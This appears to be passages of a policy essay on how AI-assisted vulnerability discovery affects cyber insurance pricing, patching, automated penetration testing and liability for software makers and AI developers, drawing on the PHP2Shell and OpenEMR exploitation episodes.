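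These figures don't measure the number of victims, so a flaw used once against one server counts the same as a flaw used against thousands. For a rough idea of what a doubling could cost, suppose that attackers get in through software flaws in half of ransomware cases, and that the number of those cases doubles. On Coalition's 2025 figures, that would add $420 to the $1,790 that an average policy costs in claims. This is an increase of 23%, and the insurer in the earlier pricing example starts losing money at an increase of 17%.

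The official lists miss some attacks as well. OpenEMR is free medical-records software used by an estimated 100,000 providers. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November and set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, and intruders stole database passwords and installed back doors. None of the eight flaws was in CISA's catalogue, so a clinic that relied on it would have seen no reason to patch them quickly. All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so a handful of people may have been responsible.

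### The mass attack that didn't come

PHP2Shell is the best single piece of evidence for the optimists. It is a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers had noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. Months of secret preparation followed, in which the largest web hosts got the fixes before the public release on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

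A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Many people had expected mass break-ins within hours. Japan's banks had gone offline. By 28 October, sensors run by the monitoring firm GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists two successes, both by the same attacker against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable.

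Researchers at Palo Alto Networks first said that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, then withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm how the intruders got in (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

One attack clearly did work. On 25 October the Israeli security firm Dream observed a suspected China-linked attacker who had taken full control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) sets out how the attacker narrowed the field:

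| Stage | Firewalls left |
|---|---|
| Management page reachable from the internet | about 19,000 |
| Replied with their software version | about 5,000 |
| In the chosen countries, with the right version of PHP | 240 |
| Fully taken over | 25 |

The attacker, who had installed Claude Code, compromised about one in ten of the final targets. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. The exploit was private and built for a single brand of firewall. CISA added the PHP flaws to its catalogue on 26 October, so a federal agency that waited for the listing would have been a day late. Arghire (2026) reported at the end of the month, in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, that no WordPress site had been compromised, although more than 22 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

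The danger continued after October. Two weeks after the release, nearly 30 million servers still had not been updated, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and users already had a second round of fixes to install. In late November another flaw reopened the same line of attack, as Arghire (2026) explains in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. But on 3 December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that no mass attack had happened by then.

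How much this should reassure an insurer depends on why the attack didn't come. Whittaker's verdict is "We got lucky." One reason was that the biggest hosts got fixes early. That depended on secrecy, which was already failing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, when smaller hosts had no fix. The flaws were also hard to exploit, but that will protect fewer systems as models get better at fitting an exploit to a particular machine, which is what the attack on the firewalls involved.

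Some attackers may be patient. The security firm CYFIRMA described a suspected North Korean group that was probing 216 unpatched or half-protected systems slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. Such break-ins could take months to discover.

One month without a mass attack is also weak evidence. An insurer who thought such a flaw had a 30% chance of causing one would still expect no mass attack 70% of the time.

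### Does more searching favour attackers or defenders?

The theoretical case for the optimists comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws. Suppose that a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of useful flaws is

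S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws in a system that has 1,000 of them. If each finds 100, the attacker can expect to hold 90 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 250 if each finds 500, then falls back to 90 if each finds 900. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

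The result holds only if the stock of flaws is limited and few new ones arrive. The basic model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap would help the defender, and some evidence from 2026 suggests that discoveries do overlap, since different AI models keep reporting the same flaws in open-source code. The other conditions seem less likely to hold. The PHP flaws had been there for more than a decade, so defenders of old software may be far from having found half of its flaws. New code brings new flaws, and fixes sometimes do too. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

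The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, and then each firm has to install it. Let f be the share of the flaws found by defenders that a particular firm has actually fixed. The attacker's useful flaws against that firm become A × (1 − f × D/N). With 1,000 flaws and equal searching:

| Flaws found by each side | Firm fixes all of them | Firm fixes 80% | Firm fixes 12% |
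|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 300 | 470 |
| 900 | 90 | 252 | 803 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 880 |

When f is one half or less, there is no turning point, and more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. The 12% in the last column is the share of Project Glasswing's reported flaws known to be patched in November, and it should rise. But the column still understates the risk to a firm that is slow to patch, because a published fix also shows attackers where to look for flaws they had not found. This is a reason to doubt the more hopeful result in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that cheap discovery can be enough without cheap repair.

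Slow repair is also part of the pessimists' case. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, though a coordinated effort could later shift the balance towards defenders. They reviewed what AI had been shown to do at each stage of attack and defence, but did not build a formal model. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats and handle alerts but seldom to sort and repair flaws, and their argument assumes that this will continue.

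The gap has narrowed for leading software companies. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks have shipped record numbers of fixes, and APNIC describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used AI to help resolve hundreds of issues in one release cycle. Among volunteer projects, the gap has, if anything, grown. The paper is also out of date on what AI can do for attackers. Guo and colleagues left out attacks on cryptography because they were beyond AI at the time, but AI has since found weaknesses in algorithms that protect the internet.

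Bono assumes that the attacker's AI reduces what each dollar of defence achieves, and favours sharing warnings between firms. Sharing works only if a warning reaches other firms while it is still useful. The French company CrowdSec does this on a large scale, collecting attack reports from 500,000 servers and passing on protections. But CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that attackers borrow machines and then discard them, and the suspected North Korean attackers described by CYFIRMA abandoned a machine at the first sign of blocking. Against such attackers, a shared list of bad addresses quickly goes out of date, though a shared description of their method should last longer.

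Firms can also stack several defences, so that an intruder must beat them all. In October's firewall attack, the firewall was itself one of the layers that failed, but the intruder also needed a management page open to the internet and a separate Linux flaw known since May, as well as the PHP flaws. A firm that had fixed the Linux flaw would have denied the intruder full control. However, if AI weakens every layer, the losses compound, even if no single defence gets dramatically worse. If each of four independent defences stops half of all attacks, about 6% get through. If AI lets attackers past each one two-thirds of the time, about 20% get through, more than three times as many.

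### Who gets the protection?

The first and last columns of the table of flaws can describe two neighbouring firms that use the same software, so defenders as a group may be gaining while many of them lose.

PHP2Shell split them in this way, though not neatly by size. A small shop whose website sat with one of the biggest hosts may have been protected before 21 October without its owner having heard of the flaws. A business of the same size that ran its own server got the fix on the day the flaws became public, and had to install it. Some victims of the firewall attack were on a government-affiliated network, which presumably had more money for security than either business. Protection depended on whether somebody competent was in a position to apply the fix, and how soon they got it.

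CrowdSec tracked 332 exploited flaws between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers first used 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week, and another 22% within a month. If a firm waited a week to install every fix, attacks would already have begun on 63% of these flaws. If it waited a month, they would have begun on 85%. Rapid7 data covered by Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* put the one-week figure at 71% for the third quarter of 2026. Both sets of figures measure the time to the first attack on anybody, not on a given firm.

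There is much less evidence about which firms use AI in their own defence. Guo and colleagues found that its most advanced uses were detecting threats and handling alerts, which mostly help firms that already have a team to respond. Selected companies and open-source projects have had early access to the strongest models, and Guo and colleagues recommend such access as a way to favour defenders. When the developer of a product like Chrome has it, everyone who lets the browser update itself benefits, but it does little for a clinic running an old copy of OpenEMR.

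This matters for prices because a fair average can hide two wrong prices. Return to the insurer that charges $3,000 and expects $1,800 in claims, and suppose that AI makes half of its clients much safer and the other half less safe:

| Clients | Expected claims | Premium that covers costs and the $300 margin |
|---|---|---|
| Get fixes early | $600 | $1,800 |
| Patch late | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Average | $1,800 | $3,000 |

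The insurer's total claims have not changed, so it would see no reason in its accounts to change the price. But the late patchers are paying 29% less than they should, and they get no warning from the premium. A rival could also offer the safer clients a $2,000 premium, and Coalition expects careful insurers to win them this way.

### Which prices could be right?

A flat insurance premium is easiest to justify for a client whose important systems are run by large providers or update themselves, and who has few of its own devices exposed to the internet. For such a client, AI may have lowered the risk from software flaws, though not the risk of being tricked into sending money. This justification should hold for a policy sold in December 2026, but not much longer. Open-weight models may match GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027, so the insurer has good reason to reassess the risk before offering the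 same price for 2028.

The evidence doesn't support a flat premium, even now, for a client that runs its own exposed servers and takes a month to patch them. The number of flaws under attack seems to have risen sharply since the summer, attackers use most of them within a week, and October's good luck came from fixes that such a client was among the last to install. The evidence also doesn't support a security budget of zero at a clinic that keeps its own records system, unless the clinic can pass the job to someone who patches promptly.

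Lower bounties can be right for a company that searches its own code as thoroughly as Google does. But even Google partly reversed its Chrome cuts, so such bounties need to be rechecked with each new generation of models. This reasoning does not apply to projects like PHP. Whittaker reports that PHP's foundation is getting more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, while large technology companies fail to pay for their share of its use. Those companies were among the main beneficiaries when the secret repair effort worked. Their contributions would be adequate only if volunteers could keep repeating that effort as reports increase, and the backlog in open-source software suggests that they can't.

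## What would make the incentives respond sooner?

A larger bounty does little for a project like PHP, which already receives more reports than its contributors can handle. Companies that depend on such a project could instead pay for repairs, either by offering a reward for each accepted fix or by paying a maintainer's salary so that somebody has time to review, test and release fixes.

### Paying for repairs

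Repairing reported flaws would cost little by the standards of the companies involved. Suppose it takes ten hours to check a flaw, repair it and release the fix, at $100 an hour. Anthropic was reporting about 149 flaws a week to open-source projects, so keeping up with them would cost about $7.7 million a year. Clearing November's backlog of 4,458 would cost another $4.5 million. In 2025, Google alone paid outsiders $17.1 million for finding flaws.

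AI may bring down the cost of finding and fixing flaws. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Continuum that finds flaws, checks which are exploitable and works towards a fix. In AWS's smallest pricing example, a customer with a million lines of code pays $1,200 a month to process 100 vulnerabilities, or $12 each. That doesn't include the maintainer's time, and curl's maintainers usually had to write the fix themselves even when an AI had proposed one.

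A reward per fix has some of the same problems as a bounty. It would attract people who submit patches they haven't checked, and a dishonest contributor could plant a bug and later collect the reward for removing it. Paying maintainers a salary avoids both problems, though even with funding, it takes time to train people to understand decades-old code. Finding someone to pay is harder, since each user of a shared library gains too little to fund its repair alone. Governments can pay, as Germany has since 2022 through its Sovereign Tech Fund for open-source maintenance.

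### Insurers that watch their clients all year

An insurer could scan its clients' systems continuously instead of checking them once a year, warn clients about new flaws, and raise the deductible or the price for those who ignore the warning. In the earlier pricing example, a doubling of attacks cost the insurer $900 per policy even if it noticed at once, because it had to wait for renewals. If it could change every client's terms within a month, it would lose about $150 per policy.

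*A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling* (Hinton, 2026) describes a system that the insurer Mosaic launched in September for small and medium-sized firms. Mosaic can change its pricing rules within 24 to 48 hours, and it keeps monitoring clients after they buy. But as Mosaic describes them, the new rules shape the next application, so existing policies still run for their remaining months. Monitoring from outside is also limited, because a scan can reveal that a firm uses a certain tool but not what the firm uses it for.

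Insurers have information that their clients lack. *The 2026 InsurSec Report* (At-Bay, 2026) links one widely used device to a 53% increase in ransomware claims. An insurer that spots such a pattern early can warn every client with that device.

Insurance can also make clients less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, finds that insurers do best when they specialise in one industry or when their clients own them. They also try harder to prevent losses when a single loss could be ruinous.

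Cyber insurance for small firms meets few of these conditions. Inspecting a small client costs too much relative to its premium, and industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Competition also weakens the incentive, because once an insurer has helped a client become safer, a rival can offer a lower premium without having paid for the help. Criminals also adapt, and may prefer victims whose insurers can pay the ransom.

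Trout nevertheless thinks cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. The NotPetya malware cost them about $3 billion in 2017, yet US insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, but that can't be the whole explanation if claims were already climbing throughout 2019, as CyberCube says. An insurer can also price its total risk correctly while charging careful and careless clients the same.

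Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its security still pays the same premium. They conclude that cyber insurance has done little to strengthen security.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues are more hopeful in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). They report that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 to 74 points during the ransomware surge of 2020. They also cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' efforts to prevent attacks may explain only part of these differences. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by choosing safer clients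 or charging more, and firms that buy insurance may already be more careful.

### How big a discount would a small firm need?

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Whether these discounts change behaviour depends on what the better security costs and who benefits from it.

By Coalition's figures, a small client has a 1.21% chance of a claim each year, and the average claim is $77,000. Suppose such a client pays $1,550 for its policy, and a contractor would install all its fixes within three days for an extra $75 a month, or $900 a year. If this prevented 30% of successful attacks, the insurer would save about $280 a year in claims.

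Faster patching also reduces the firm's uninsured losses. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that insurance covers only 28% of an insured firm's losses in the average breach. At that share, a $77,000 claim comes with $198,000 of uninsured losses, and faster patching saves the firm about $719 a year. The firm then needs a discount of only $181 to cover the rest of the $900.

| Share of losses that the policy covers | Discount needed now | Discount needed if attacks double |
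|---|---|---|
| 28% | $181 (12%) | None |
| 50% | $620 (40%) | $341 (22%) |
| 100% | $900 (58%) | $900 (58%) |
| *Most the insurer can offer without losing money* | *$280 (18%)* | *$559 (36%)* |

At today's claim rate, a discount works only in the first row, and it leaves the insurer just $99 to check that the firm actually patches faster. If attacks double, a discount also works for a firm with half its losses covered. An owner who wrongly believes the policy covers everything is in the third row, where the insurer can't afford a large enough discount. A letter listing what the policy excludes might do more than a 25% discount to get that owner to patch faster.

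The insurer could also buy the patching. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) proposes that small firms delegate prevention to the insurer or to a security company working with it. If a contractor would do the work in bulk for $250 per client, the insurer in the example could provide it free and still come out $30 ahead. It would have to recover the money within the year, before a rival could take the client.

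### Testing with AI agents

Replacing yearly penetration tests with monthly ones would cut the average time between a new flaw appearing and the next test from six months to about 15 days. *A Pen Test Is A Snapshot* (Hinton, 2026) describes a defence supplier that held four security certificates when a quiet server move left more than 17,000 network ports open to outside connections. The story comes from the head of a monitoring company, who says the gap would otherwise have stayed open until the next annual review.

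Frequent testing used to be too expensive for most firms. The same article mentions a client that spent £25,000 on one test and had nothing left to fix what it found. AI agents have changed the price. AWS charges $50 per task-hour, counting each of the tasks that run in parallel. AWS Marketplace's *XBOW Lightspeed* and AWS Marketplace's *Aikido AI Pentest* list single tests from XBOW and its competitor Aikido:

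| Test | Price of one | Twelve a year |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, one new programming interface | $173 | $2,080 |
| AWS, online shop | $1,200 | $14,400 |
| AWS, complex business service | $1,563 | $18,760 |
| XBOW, small application | $4,000 | $48,000 |
| Aikido, standard test | $4,000 | $48,000 |

The best comparison of AI agents with human testers is already a year old. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, outscored half of the professionals and cost about $18 an hour. It reported more false flaws than the professionals did. It also struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of them found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers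 wouldn't load its page.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the result is little evidence of whether the defences would have stopped an intruder. An assessor could test this by giving an agent an ordinary employee's account and recording whether anybody noticed before the agent reached customers' data, instead of confirming that a monitoring system is switched on. AISI ran a similar exercise on its own cloud platform, and the basic alerting system failed.

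The value of a pass would depend on how capable the testing agent was. A control that stops a $173 test may not stop GPT-6.2 Astra, and a firm could tune its alarms to recognise the tester's usual methods, so assessors would need to change agents as models improve. Low cost estimates from laboratories can also mislead. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reported a cost of about $3 per confirmed finding, but on a practice network deliberately filled with flaws.

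Agents can also break the systems they test. *AI Agents Now Run Pentests On Their Own* (Hinton, 2026) describes an agent from the company PortSwigger that sent 15,312 requests to a mock online shop in 59 seconds. It found five serious flaws without logging in, but that much traffic could disrupt a real shop. PortSwigger therefore enforces the agent's limits with ordinary software outside the AI model.

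Neither auditors nor insurers give firms much credit for such tests yet. The security company Astra quotes the payment card council as calling penetration testing "fundamentally a manual, skilled process", so a firm that must comply with the council's rules still has to pay for a human test. PortSwigger said that, as far as it knew, the insurance question had not come up. The council's view has some support from CREST, an industry body for security testers, which found that testers use AI mainly for reconnaissance, analysis and reporting, and rely on people for the riskier stages.

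### Making software companies pay for insecure products

A clinic can test its own network, but it can't repair the records software it bought. The software's maker can repair it but seldom has to compensate customers when a flaw harms them. Liability would make the maker take those losses into account.

The EU is about to try this with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date, so no court has yet applied it to insecure software. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and it can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. A court can reduce the award if the victim carelessly failed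 to install an available update.

The directive will do less for businesses than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage and data loss. Property and data used for work are largely excluded. A firm that loses a week's income to ransomware gets nothing, and neither does a patient whose records merely leak. The directive would also do little to raise the security budget of the supplier in the earlier example, because its 200 clients are businesses.

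American software makers face even less legal risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that they sell software "as-is" and disclaim liability in contracts that customers can't negotiate. US courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still uphold them for software.

The main argument against strict liability is that every large program has flaws, even when it is carefully written. A small company could face ruin over a mistake that no reasonable effort would have caught, while a large one would raise its prices. Lawmakers could limit the damage by protecting makers that follow good practice, but they would have to define good practice, and the definition could go out of date as quickly as a patch deadline. The EU exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity, which protects volunteers from liability. A company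 that builds their code into its product is liable for it, so it has a reason to help pay for fixes.

### Making AI developers pay for attacks

When a criminal uses an AI model to steal from a firm, the developer collects the usage fees and the firm bears the loss. Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent $100 million in losses from attacks that use its model. If the developer had to pay 10% of those losses, monitoring would save it only $10 million, so it would not have a financial reason to buy the monitoring until its share passed 20%.

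However, the attackers might switch to an open-weight model. If 90% of the blocked attacks happened anyway, the developer would spend $20 million to save victims $10 million. Liability for misuse would therefore help most against attacks that only the strongest closed models can carry out, during the months before open models catch up.

Stolen accounts complicate the question of who should pay. *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) describes a hacking agent, sold on a criminal forum, that uses stolen keys to run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Insurers including QBE have begun to cap what they will pay towards the key owner's bill. The caps give customers a reason to guard their keys, but the developer is better placed to notice when someone uses an accountancy firm's key to attack hospitals.

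Legal scholars disagree about how much liability and insurance can achieve. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that insurance won't make AI companies account for the harm they cause unless the law first makes them liable for it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff reply that liability won't do it either, because insurers will cover the cost and price it as crudely as they price cyber risk. They favour rules set in advance, such as compulsory audits and incident reports. California's SB 53 takes that approach by requiring large developers to report risks and safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI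 Liability Directive.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm only, preferably from an insurer that the developers own together. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power, where a specialist insurer employs its own engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums on what it finds. Unlike AI security, though, reactor safety doesn't involve opponents who frequently change tactics. Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid blame rather than prevent harm, for example by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings out of court. Trout thinks clear, strict liability would limit this.

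Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have insurance, so under strict liability customers would pay for the same protection twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. Insurance for AI-related harm may also be hard to find. CSIS cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some harms would exceed any policy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for punitive damages when a developer took such a risk but the worst didn't happen, because a bankrupt company can't pay afterwards.

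### Sharing data and rehearsing bad years

After the ransomware losses of 2019, insurers raised prices only once they had a full year's accounts. They would have seen the trend sooner in pooled claims data. The insurer in the earlier example, with 500 clients in one industry, could miss a doubling in its claim rate for months. Twenty such insurers pooling their data would expect about 13 claims a month in total, and would probably notice a jump to 26.

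Medicine has an encouraging precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to work out safer practices. By the 1990s, anaesthesia deaths had fallen from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and Trout and colleagues say that many credit the project with a large part of the fall. Cyber data would go out of date much faster, because attackers adapt to safer practices.

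Several large insurers have pooled cyber data since 2021 through a company called CyberAcuView, but others see their claims records as a competitive advantage. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack because people suing the client could obtain them. Victims also have little reason to volunteer information. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites research showing that recorded US breaches rose substantially once states required firms to disclose them, which suggests that better data will depend partly on legal duties to report.

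Even complete data describes only past attacks, so insurers need scenarios to price attacks that haven't happened yet. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a strong open-weight model will double its clients' claims next year. For a policy with a $3,000 premium and $1,800 of expected claims, that adds $180 to the expected claims, so the premium should rise by 6% before anyone has made an extra claim.

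Insurers have sometimes acted on a danger before it caused many losses. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, but estimated the chance of a serious one at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year. A government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000, but a later study found the insurers' estimate roughly right. Before 2000, insurers excluded losses from the date failures expected in computers and pressed clients to fix the problem. Trout concludes more broadly that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even with poor data, and suffer their worst losses from dangers they never considered, such as the September 11 attacks.

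Insurers have recognised the danger of AI attackers, but their prices still fell for most of 2026. A scenario test would correct an insurer that underestimates the danger, but an insurer with spare capital could accept the result and still keep its price low to win clients. Regulators could change that by requiring insurers to hold enough capital to survive the scenario, since an insurer that must set money aside for a bad year has a reason to charge for it.
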